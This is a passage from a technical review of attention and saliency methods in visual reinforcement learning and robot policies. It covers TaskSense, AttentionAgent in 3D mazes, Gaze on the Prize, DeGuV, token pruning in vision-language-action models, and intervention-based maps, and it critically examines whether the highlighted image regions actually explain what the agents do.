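Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, ran a modern counterpart of the noise experiment. They trained agents on six simulated control tasks, with a randomly chosen video frame behind the body at every step. Their agent divides the image into an 8-by-8 grid and dims the cells it treats as irrelevant. In the task where a two-legged cheetah must run, the attention stayed on the legs with both plain and changing backgrounds.

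TaskSense differs from AttentionAgent in two ways that may explain why the background did not capture its attention. It computes its mask from the agent's memory before the current frame arrives, so a new background cannot affect the mask in the frame where it first appears. It is also trained to infer the agent's last action from how the masked image changed, an extra objective called inverse dynamics. The legs provide information about that action that the random background lacks. Without this objective, the attention became diffuse and the scores dropped.

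With changing backgrounds, TaskSense averaged 490 over the six tasks, compared with 397 for DreamerV3, an agent that reconstructs the whole image. With plain backgrounds, TaskSense averaged 708 and DreamerV3 averaged 777. On the cheetah task, TaskSense scored 755 with a plain background and 402 with a changing one, although the marks were on the legs in both cases.

The inverse dynamics objective favours marking the parts of the image that reveal what the agent has just done, which may not be the parts that determine what it does next. In DoomTakeCover, for instance, the player's actions don't cause a fireball's flight, so this objective alone would give an agent little reason to mark the fireball. Islam and Huber acknowledge that their method may focus on the wrong features when the two differ.

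Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *StarWM*, combined inverse dynamics with an objective that favours predictable content, and found that adding reward prediction helps the attention follow relevant objects the agent doesn't control. They also tested their attention map by intervention, using their network's ability to redraw an image from an object, a background and a map. When they combined an object from one image with the map from another, the object appeared where the map indicated. This is better evidence than judging a map by eye, but it shows how the map affects the redrawn image, not the agent's actions.

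### A readable policy and a robust one

Readable marks and robust behaviour often appear together in demonstrations. For example, *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) shows attention staying on the relevant regions from the training background to the hardest video backgrounds. Marks can also land in the wrong place on new images, as the input mask of Horsch and colleagues did on an unseen Procgen level. But marks that stay in the right place do not ensure that the policy still works. In a robot experiment in Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Attention from Action, for Action*, the marked regions stayed on the relevant objects when the background changed, but success at carrying coffee beans fell from 85% to 35%.

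One reason is that the relevant region can itself look different against a new background. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, trained simulated robots on images partly covered by unrelated pictures, and measured how far success fell below its normal level when the scene changed:

| What the training images covered | Loss with new backgrounds | Loss with extra objects |
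|---|---|---|
| Everything outside the salient regions, completely | 55 points | 6 points |
| The whole image, equally | 21 points | 31 points |
| The whole image, but salient regions less | 13 points | 6 points |

When the salient regions were left untouched in training, the policy learned to ignore extra objects but not to recognise important objects against a new background. Covering the whole image equally, without using saliency, worked much better for new backgrounds, so knowing which regions matter is not enough on its own to make a policy robust.

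An opaque policy can also be fairly robust. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of agent on about 30 variations of 17 Atari games. Most variations made the game easier, such as by stopping all the cars on a road the player must cross. Every kind of agent lost a significant part of its score. The decision-tree agents of Delfosse and colleagues, whose choices a person can trace, lost the least, about 20%. But IMPALA, which uses a large, opaque convolutional network, still scored above the human reference level on average.

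Their Pong variation avoids a problem with the earlier experiment, in which hiding the enemy created pictures the agents had never seen. The enemy stays visible but stops moving while the ball approaches the agent. Agents that used the enemy's paddle to locate the ball still did worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) reports that blanking out everything except the objects makes Atari agents much more robust to visual changes. Blanking would not remove this shortcut, since the enemy's paddle is one of those objects.

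## Do the readings hold in 3D scenes, on robots and in vision-language models?

In CarRacing the car stays at the same place in the picture, and in DoomTakeCover the player only moves sideways. When an agent walks through a maze or a robot moves its camera, every object changes size and position in the image from step to step, so a short list of coordinates is less informative. Researchers have trained agents that act on small parts of the image in 3D mazes and on robot arms, but they have rarely intervened to test whether the marked parts explain the actions. In large models, a marked patch can also contain information from anywhere in the image.

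### Ten patches in a 3D maze

Ruiz-Serra, White and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Self-Attention Based Visual Navigation in the Real World*, moved AttentionAgent into the mazes of DeepMind Lab with few changes. The agent still selects ten patches of 7 by 7 pixels, but the image is smaller, 64 by 64 pixels, which gives 225 patches instead of 529. Ten patches can therefore cover up to 12% of the image, compared with 5% in CarRacing. The baseline agent has the same 3,667 parameters as the original. (The researchers give "less than 4000" for their agents in general, but by the same count the version that receives both colour and depth has 4,059.)

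The agent can turn, step sideways, and move forward or back. It makes 900 decisions in each one-minute episode. It earns 10 points each time it reaches the goal and 1 point for each apple it collects. Most of the agents also earned 0.1 points for every new part of the maze they visited. The researchers trained them with CMA-ES, using 64 candidates, eight episodes per candidate and 1,200 generations. The total was about 614,000 episodes, less than a tenth of the original training run in CarRacing.

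In a maze where the goal never moves, agents scored above 60 within 100 million training steps, 60 being the score for reaching the goal five times and collecting ten apples. Positions alone are evidently enough to get around a 3D maze, but a fixed goal also lets an agent memorise a route. The researchers therefore tested the best agents 200 times each in other mazes with different sizes, colours and textures, and report that the agents could apply what they had learned to these mazes. Agents trained in a larger maze with a randomly placed goal transferred better. Testing a blind agent, like the one Cobbe and colleagues used for Procgen, would show how much these scores depend on the picture.

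The extra reward for exploring made training about twice as fast in the small maze and four times as fast in the large one, but the final scores were lower. A penalty for hitting walls led the agents to avoid collisions by staying where they were.

### Depth, overlap and the number of patches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also gave some agents a depth channel, which records the distance to the surface at each pixel. Agents that saw only colour tended to mark the boundary between floor and wall, and were sometimes distracted by patterns on the walls or the score panel at the bottom of the screen. Agents with depth instead marked apples, the floor and the vertical edges of corners, a selection the researchers call more "human-like".

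Depth probably helps the ranking find the maze's structure, since a painted pattern on a flat wall hardly shows in a depth image. Agents that received only depth also did about as well in unfamiliar mazes as the others. But this doesn't establish whether the controller uses the apples, since it receives only their coordinates. The researchers judged the marks by eye. A simple test would be to remove the apples from one corridor and check whether the agent still turns into it.

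Agents that kept five patches outscored agents that kept ten in the training maze but did worse in other mazes. This is the reverse of what Tang and colleagues found on noise backgrounds, where keeping fewer patches lowered the score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suspect overfitting. With five patches the controller has fewer inputs, so evolution has fewer weights to find. Five positions may also be enough to recognise places in a maze the agent has visited thousands of times.

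The patches did not need to overlap. The researchers tried patches of 3 by 3 pixels at intervals of four pixels, and patches of 7 by 7 at intervals of eight. Agents with non-overlapping patches scored as high as any others and transferred better, perhaps because overlapping patches tend to cluster on one object while separate ones spread out. Ten of the small patches cover 90 of the 4,096 pixels, about 2% of the image.

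These layouts also give a stronger guarantee than the original design. Neighbouring patches are separated by a one-pixel gap, so with the small patches the agent never reads 44% of the pixels, and those pixels can't affect the vote or the action.

### Photographs without a robot

The real-world part of this study used photographs and video and did not involve moving a robot. The researchers passed these images through the patch ranking of agents trained in the simulated mazes and drew the selected patches on them. They conclude that the agents pick out useful features even in low-contrast pictures with very different colours, and that this could help bridge the "reality gap", the difference between a simulator's images and a real camera's.

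This evidence concerns only selection, and it was again judged by eye. Some of the pictures show selections that the trained agent could not have used. One marks 80 patches, but the controller accepts exactly ten positions. The researchers present the adjustable number of patches as an advantage, because a later part of a larger system could use more patches when it needs them. A first step towards testing the agent itself would have been to run its controller on video from a corridor and check whether the turns it proposed led away from the walls.

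### One gaze region for a robot arm

Lee, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze on the Prize*, let a simulated robot arm concentrate on a single region of the image. They argue that what matters for handling objects is usually confined to one or a few connected areas. A convolutional network first turns the camera image into feature maps. A small module then predicts five numbers: two for the centre of the gaze, μ, and three for its width, height and tilt, which form the matrix Σ. These define a Gaussian, a smooth hill of weights. In its usual form, the weight at position p is

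weight(p) = exp(−½ (p − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (p − μ))

The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0.61 one standard deviation away, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. The agent multiplies the feature maps by these weights before choosing an action.

To teach the module where to look, Lee and colleagues compare similar views that led to different results. They store the feature maps of past images together with the return of the episode each came from. For one stored image, the anchor, they find the 16 most similar ones, then pick one with a higher return than the anchor (the positive) and one with a lower return (the negative). If two views are nearly the same but one preceded success and the other failure, the cause is probably visible in the places where they differ. The loss is

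max(0, D(anchor, positive) − D(anchor, negative) + 0.5)

where D is the distance between two feature maps after the gaze has weighted them. Suppose the gaze rests on the table, and the distances are 0.2 and 0.3. The loss is then 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.4. If the gaze moves to the gap between gripper and cube and the distances become 0.1 and 0.7, the sum is negative and the loss is zero. This loss trains only the gaze, because the stored feature maps are fixed. A second term pulls the size of the gaze towards a value that the researchers chose, so its size is no more a finding about the task than AttentionAgent's K is.

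The researchers trained agents on seven ManiSkill3 tasks, with three runs each, and counted the steps needed to reach a 50% success rate. The same agent without a gaze needed 2.52 times as many steps to reach that rate when pushing a cube with a peg, and 1.86 times as many when pushing a T-shaped block into position. Only the full method got above 50% when the arm had to stand a peg upright. The comparison of returns made little difference in easy tasks such as pushing or picking up a cube.

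The full method runs about a third fewer steps per second than the baseline, but it still reached 50% success with the T-shaped block in 80% of the baseline's time. When the researchers applied the comparison only every second or fourth update to save computation, training took about 15% longer than the baseline.

They also trained agents in scenes with randomly placed objects that resembled the relevant ones in shape and colour. With the T-shaped block, an agent whose gaze learned only from the ordinary reward failed and did worse than the agent without a gaze. Comparing returns fixed this. The clutter was present during training, so the experiment doesn't show how well the gaze works with objects that were absent from training.

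### What one gaze region cannot show

Lee and colleagues say that the gaze makes the agent's actions more explainable, and they show pictures in which it stays on one area while ordinary patch attention scatters. They did not test whether the arm still moves the same way when the area outside the gaze is hidden. As with other kinds of soft attention, features outside the gaze get low weights but are not removed.

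A single ellipse can also highlight the wrong part of the image. Suppose a task depends on a gripper at the left and a target at the right, and the ellipse is centred between them. If each is two standard deviations from the centre, both get a weight of 14%, while the empty table in the middle gets 100%. A viewer would conclude that the agent was looking at the table. The researchers acknowledge that tasks such as those for two arms require attention to several places, and propose using several Gaussians. In one of their tasks, picking up a cube and lifting it to a target, the agent receives the target's position as numbers, and a map of the image cannot show that input.

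The gaze is also less precise than its smooth outline suggests, because the module weights feature maps rather than pixels. In the standard Atari network, which the researchers name as an example, each feature-map cell draws on more than a quarter of the image's width.

### A mask computed from depth

The mask of Pham, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *DeGuV*, works on the pixels themselves, like the one in MaDi, but the network that produces it receives only a depth image:

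masked image = colour image ⊙ M(depth image)

Repainting the table or dimming the lights changes the colours but not the distances, so it can't change the mask. This avoids the errors that unfamiliar textures could cause in earlier input masks. Unlike MaDi's, the mask values can also reach exactly zero, so the colour of a hidden pixel has no effect on the action. Its depth can still affect the action, because depth helps to determine the mask.

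The researchers trained agents on four tasks with a simulated Franka arm and tested them in scenes with changed textures, colours and brightness. These are the average returns for two of the tasks:

| | Lifting, as in training | Lifting, hardest scenes | Peg in hole, as in training | Peg in hole, hardest scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeGuV | 444 | 227 | 381 | 372 |
| MaDi | 365 | 23 | 356 | 225 |
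| Saliency-guided training | 143 | 24 | 286 | 203 |
| Augmentation without a mask | 234 | 12 | 423 | 123 |

Across all four tasks, DeGuV kept 80% of its training performance in the hardest scenes, and MaDi kept 25%. The depth mask is a likely reason, but the agents differ in other ways, such as DeGuV's training to produce the same internal description of an image before and after augmentation. Pham and colleagues compare complete methods, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the gap is due to the mask.

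In the printed example, the mask leaves 16% of the image visible in both an easy and a hard version of the lifting scene, while MaDi's leaves 76% and 54%. A viewer can learn much more from 16%, and the scores show that what remains is enough to act on. But the 16% figure comes from one example, and the researchers did not change the visible parts one at a time to find out which ones the arm needs. Depth also doesn't distinguish colors, so if the task were to lift the red cube and leave an otherwise identical green one, a depth mask would have to show both.

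Pham and colleagues then ran the trained policy on a real Franka arm with a depth camera, without further training. They report that the mask again left the gripper, hand and cube visible, and take this as confirmation that the method generalises and is interpretable. The similar masks are encouraging evidence that selection carries over from a simulator to a real camera. Unlike Ruiz-Serra's team, they controlled a robot, but they give no success rate, so we can't tell how reliably the arm performed.

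### How many patches does a large robot policy need?

Vision-language-action models are large networks that receive camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and output robot movements. They learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, so they provide only indirect evidence about agents trained by reward. An encoder cuts each image into patches and turns each patch into a token. Processing hundreds of tokens at every step is slow, so several research groups now try to discard most of them. Their experiments also show how much of the image such a policy needs.

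*APS-VLA* (Xing, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) uses a selection method much like AttentionAgent's. A small network scores all the tokens, and the policy receives only the highest-scoring ones from each camera. The scoring network learns through a smooth approximation while the policy stays frozen. Its first objective is that the policy should choose the same actions with the kept tokens as it does with all of them, and as in the demonstrations. Its second is that the kept tokens should make it possible to predict what the camera will see a moment later. The second objective raised the success rate by a little over one percentage point.

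*ActPrune* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) selects patches by geometry instead. For a fixed camera, it keeps the patches around the path the gripper has just taken and is about to take, plus some places the model attended to in the first frame. For the camera on the robot's wrist, it corrects for the camera's own movement and discards patches whose contents have not changed.

The table gives success rates in per cent. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 are two widely used policies. LIBERO is a simulated benchmark with 40 tasks, and VLABench is a harder one with more varied objects and scenes.

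| Policy and test | All tokens | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO (Xing) | 97.0 | 96.6 | 95.8 | 93.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO (Moon) | 96.5 | 96.9 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| π0.5 on LIBERO (Moon) | 96.6 | 96.4 | 91.8 | 74.0 |
| π0.5 on VLABench (Moon) | 42.0 | 26.3 | 13.7 | not given |
| π0.5 on a real arm (Moon) | 60 | 50 | 37.5 | 15 |

For OpenVLA-OFT, 64 of the 512 tokens are almost enough on LIBERO, but even half are too few on VLABench. None of the six selection methods that Moon and colleagues compared got above 30% on VLABench with half the tokens, so the problem isn't specific to one method. On the real arm, each figure comes from 40 attempts. The drop from 60% to 50% could be chance, but the drop to 15% could not. Moon and colleagues describe the loss of success as negligible, which is true of LIBERO at moderate settings but of little else in the table. Xing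 and colleagues had better results on real robots, where their method succeeded in 61% of 200 attempts and the full policy in 60%.

A policy that does well with few tokens may hardly use the image. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that the actions of such models follow a similar course even when the images are completely masked. If a robot has learned that the bowl is always in about the same place, it can discard most of the image and still succeed. The high scores on LIBERO are therefore weak evidence that the kept patches contain what the policy acts on.

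### Marks on tokens are not marks on pixels

APS-VLA selects patches after its encoder has passed information between all the patches of an image. A token from the middle of the cup may therefore also contain information about the bowl, the lighting or the far corner of the table. When a picture shows 64 kept patches in colour and the rest greyed out, the grey areas may still influence the policy. AttentionAgent doesn't have this problem because it ranks raw pixels.

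ActPrune removes many patches before the encoder, which is closer to hiding parts of the image. Moon and colleagues point out that a patch removed this early never receives information from the rest of the scene and later layers can't recover it, so they do only part of the pruning before the encoder. When they dropped the second stage of pruning and relied on geometry alone, the success rate collapsed. Their method also replaces the removed patches with a few averaged ones, which preserve a coarse impression of the background. Leaving out the averaged patches lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on LIBERO only from 96.1% to 95.0%.

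A formula chooses most of the patches ActPrune keeps from the arm's movement, so they show what is sufficient for the task but are not a reading of the policy. APS-VLA's selection is more informative because its selector was trained to preserve the policy's actions. The policy was frozen, so it can't have learned a code with the selector, as the predictor could in the experiment with handwritten digits. But the selector may have found combinations of tokens that happen to trigger the right action, a risk it shares with SSINet.

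A third method, *POKE* (2026), comes closer to measuring each token's effect. It scores a token by how much the predicted movement would change if the camera's average token replaced it. *POKE* estimates this change from the slope of the output, so it is a gradient map with a more sensible baseline. It also trains a small network to predict the scores quickly. Like other gradient maps, it can be wrong about a change as large as replacing a whole token.

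### Hiding parts of the image from π0.5

*Embodied Interpretability* tests a large robot policy by actual intervention. Its researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 3,600 demonstrations of 18 simulated tasks, then hid random parts of the camera images and measured how much the predicted action changed. There are three cameras, and the method divides each image into 16 by 16 squares, or 768 in total. A mask decides at random which squares stay sharp and which get blurred. The score of square i is the average change over the masks that hide it:

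score(i) = Σₖ (1 − mₖ(i)) × ‖aₖ − a‖² / (N × (1 − p))

Here a is the normal action, aₖ is the action under mask k, and mₖ(i) is 0 if mask k hides square i. N is the number of masks, and p is the chance that a square stays visible. Suppose there are four masks that each hide about half the squares. If square A is hidden by the first two, which change the action by 0.8 and 0.6, its score is 1.4 / 2 = 0.7. If square B is hidden by the second and third, which change the action by 0.6 and 0.2, its score is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. Part of B's score comes from the second mask, where A may have caused the whole change, so many masks are needed to separate their effects.

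Because the masks hide combinations of squares, they can also show that the robot uses a cup even when it could find the cup in either of two camera views. The masks are applied to the image before the encoder, so the map refers to places in the image. The map's resolution is a sixteenth of the image's width, about as fine as the patches in Ruiz-Serra's maze.

The researchers used 100 masks per frame, which is few for 768 squares, so the scores of individual squares are probably noisy. They chose this number because it changed the actions least among the settings they tried, but that criterion favours gentle masks, which are not necessarily accurate. The paper is unclear about p = 0.3, which it describes both as the chance of keeping a square and as the share to be hidden. Computing one map takes about five seconds, 66 times as long as choosing an action, so the method is suitable for checking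 recordings but not for monitoring a robot as it moves.

The simulator provides the exact outline of every object, so the researchers could calculate what share of the top-scoring squares lie on things that should not matter, such as the background or unrelated objects. They call this share the nuisance mass ratio and compared it with the success rate on 41 tasks, 23 of which the policy had never trained on. When they used the top 10% of squares, the correlation was −0.77, meaning the robot failed more often on tasks where its action depended more on the background.

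This is the best evidence so far that a map of a large policy can indicate how well it will perform, but it doesn't quite establish that the map predicts generalisation. The policy succeeded in 59% of attempts at the trained tasks and 24% at the new ones. The correlation pools both groups, so part of it may only reflect that the policy behaves differently on familiar tasks. A correlation within the new tasks alone would be more convincing. Object size could also contribute to the correlation, because a smaller object leaves more background in the picture and may make the task harder. The plot's 205 points are five repetitions of the same 41 tasks, and the researchers chose the 10% cutoff after trying five.

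They also compared their maps with the model's attention weights by altering the background in three ways and checking whether the map changed more when the action changed more. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for the intervention maps and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the intervention maps, because they are made from changes in the action.

Even the better maps don't show a policy that relies on only a few relevant places. In a task where the robot closes a jar, 2% to 15% of the top squares in the wrist camera's image and 24% to 56% in the front camera's image were on irrelevant things, depending on how the researchers had altered the picture. The researchers conclude that the policy has largely learned what matters for the task but still depends somewhat on the background.

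### Looking more at the picture after reinforcement learning

Vision-language models give text answers to questions about images, and researchers increasingly use reinforcement learning to turn them into agents. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies what this training changes in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. The model was trained on four tasks: crossing a grid with holes in the ice (FrozenLake), combining two cards to make 12 (EzPoints), pushing boxes in a puzzle game (Sokoban), and finding objects in 3D rooms. Success rose from 16% to 78% in FrozenLake and from 13% to 80% in Sokoban.

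The trained agents also got better at simple questions about single images, such as how many holes there are, by up to 11 percentage points. Models that had only imitated expert play did not improve at this. To find out where the gain came from, the researchers used probes, small classifiers that try to read the right answer from the network's internal numbers:

| Probe accuracy | Before training | Later in training |
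|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, image encoder | 66–69% throughout | 66–69% throughout |
| FrozenLake, middle of the language model | 81% | 92% |
| Sokoban, image encoder | 21–24% throughout | 21–24% throughout |
| Sokoban, middle of the language model | 48% | 64% |

The researchers infer that the encoder perceives no better than before and that the language model makes better use of the encoder's output. They caution that a steady probe score doesn't rule out changes in the encoder. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Before training, a probe on the last layer could count the holes in 81% of the FrozenLake images, but the model answered correctly only 29% of the time.

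The proposed mechanism is attention. The researchers measured how much attention an average image token receives compared with an average token of any kind. This ratio rose from 0.340 to 0.358 during training, while the ratio for text fell from 2.70 to 2.66. The 5% increase is small, so they tested whether more attention to the image would help by itself. In the untrained model, they added a constant to the attention scores of all image tokens in the later layers, just before softmax.

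| Correct answers | FrozenLake | EzPoints | Sokoban | 3D rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 28.9% | 82.2% | 25.0% | 78.8% |
| More attention to the image | 33.9% | 83.3% | 27.9% | 80.5% |
| More attention to the text | 23.3% | 77.8% | 24.3% | 78.8% |

The direction is consistent, and boosting the text instead never helped. However, the gains are small. In the first three tasks, they are nine more correct answers out of 180, two out of 180 and four out of 140. The change in attention may also have been much larger than the one that reinforcement learning produces. When training set the constant, the ratio for image tokens in Sokoban rose by more than half, from 0.41 to 0.63. The experiment therefore shows that the untrained model gives too little attention to the image, but not that a 5% increase accounts for the improvement.

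This intervention does change attention, but it provides little evidence about readings in pixel space. The "where" in the paper's title refers to the choice between image and text. The added constant is the same for every image token, so it leaves their order unchanged and can't reveal which part of the picture matters. The researchers include a heatmap in which the deeper layers concentrate on a hole in the ice, but they did not test the map by covering the hole. They measured the effect on answers to questions about still images, and acknowledge that its link to success in tasks with many steps remains unknown.
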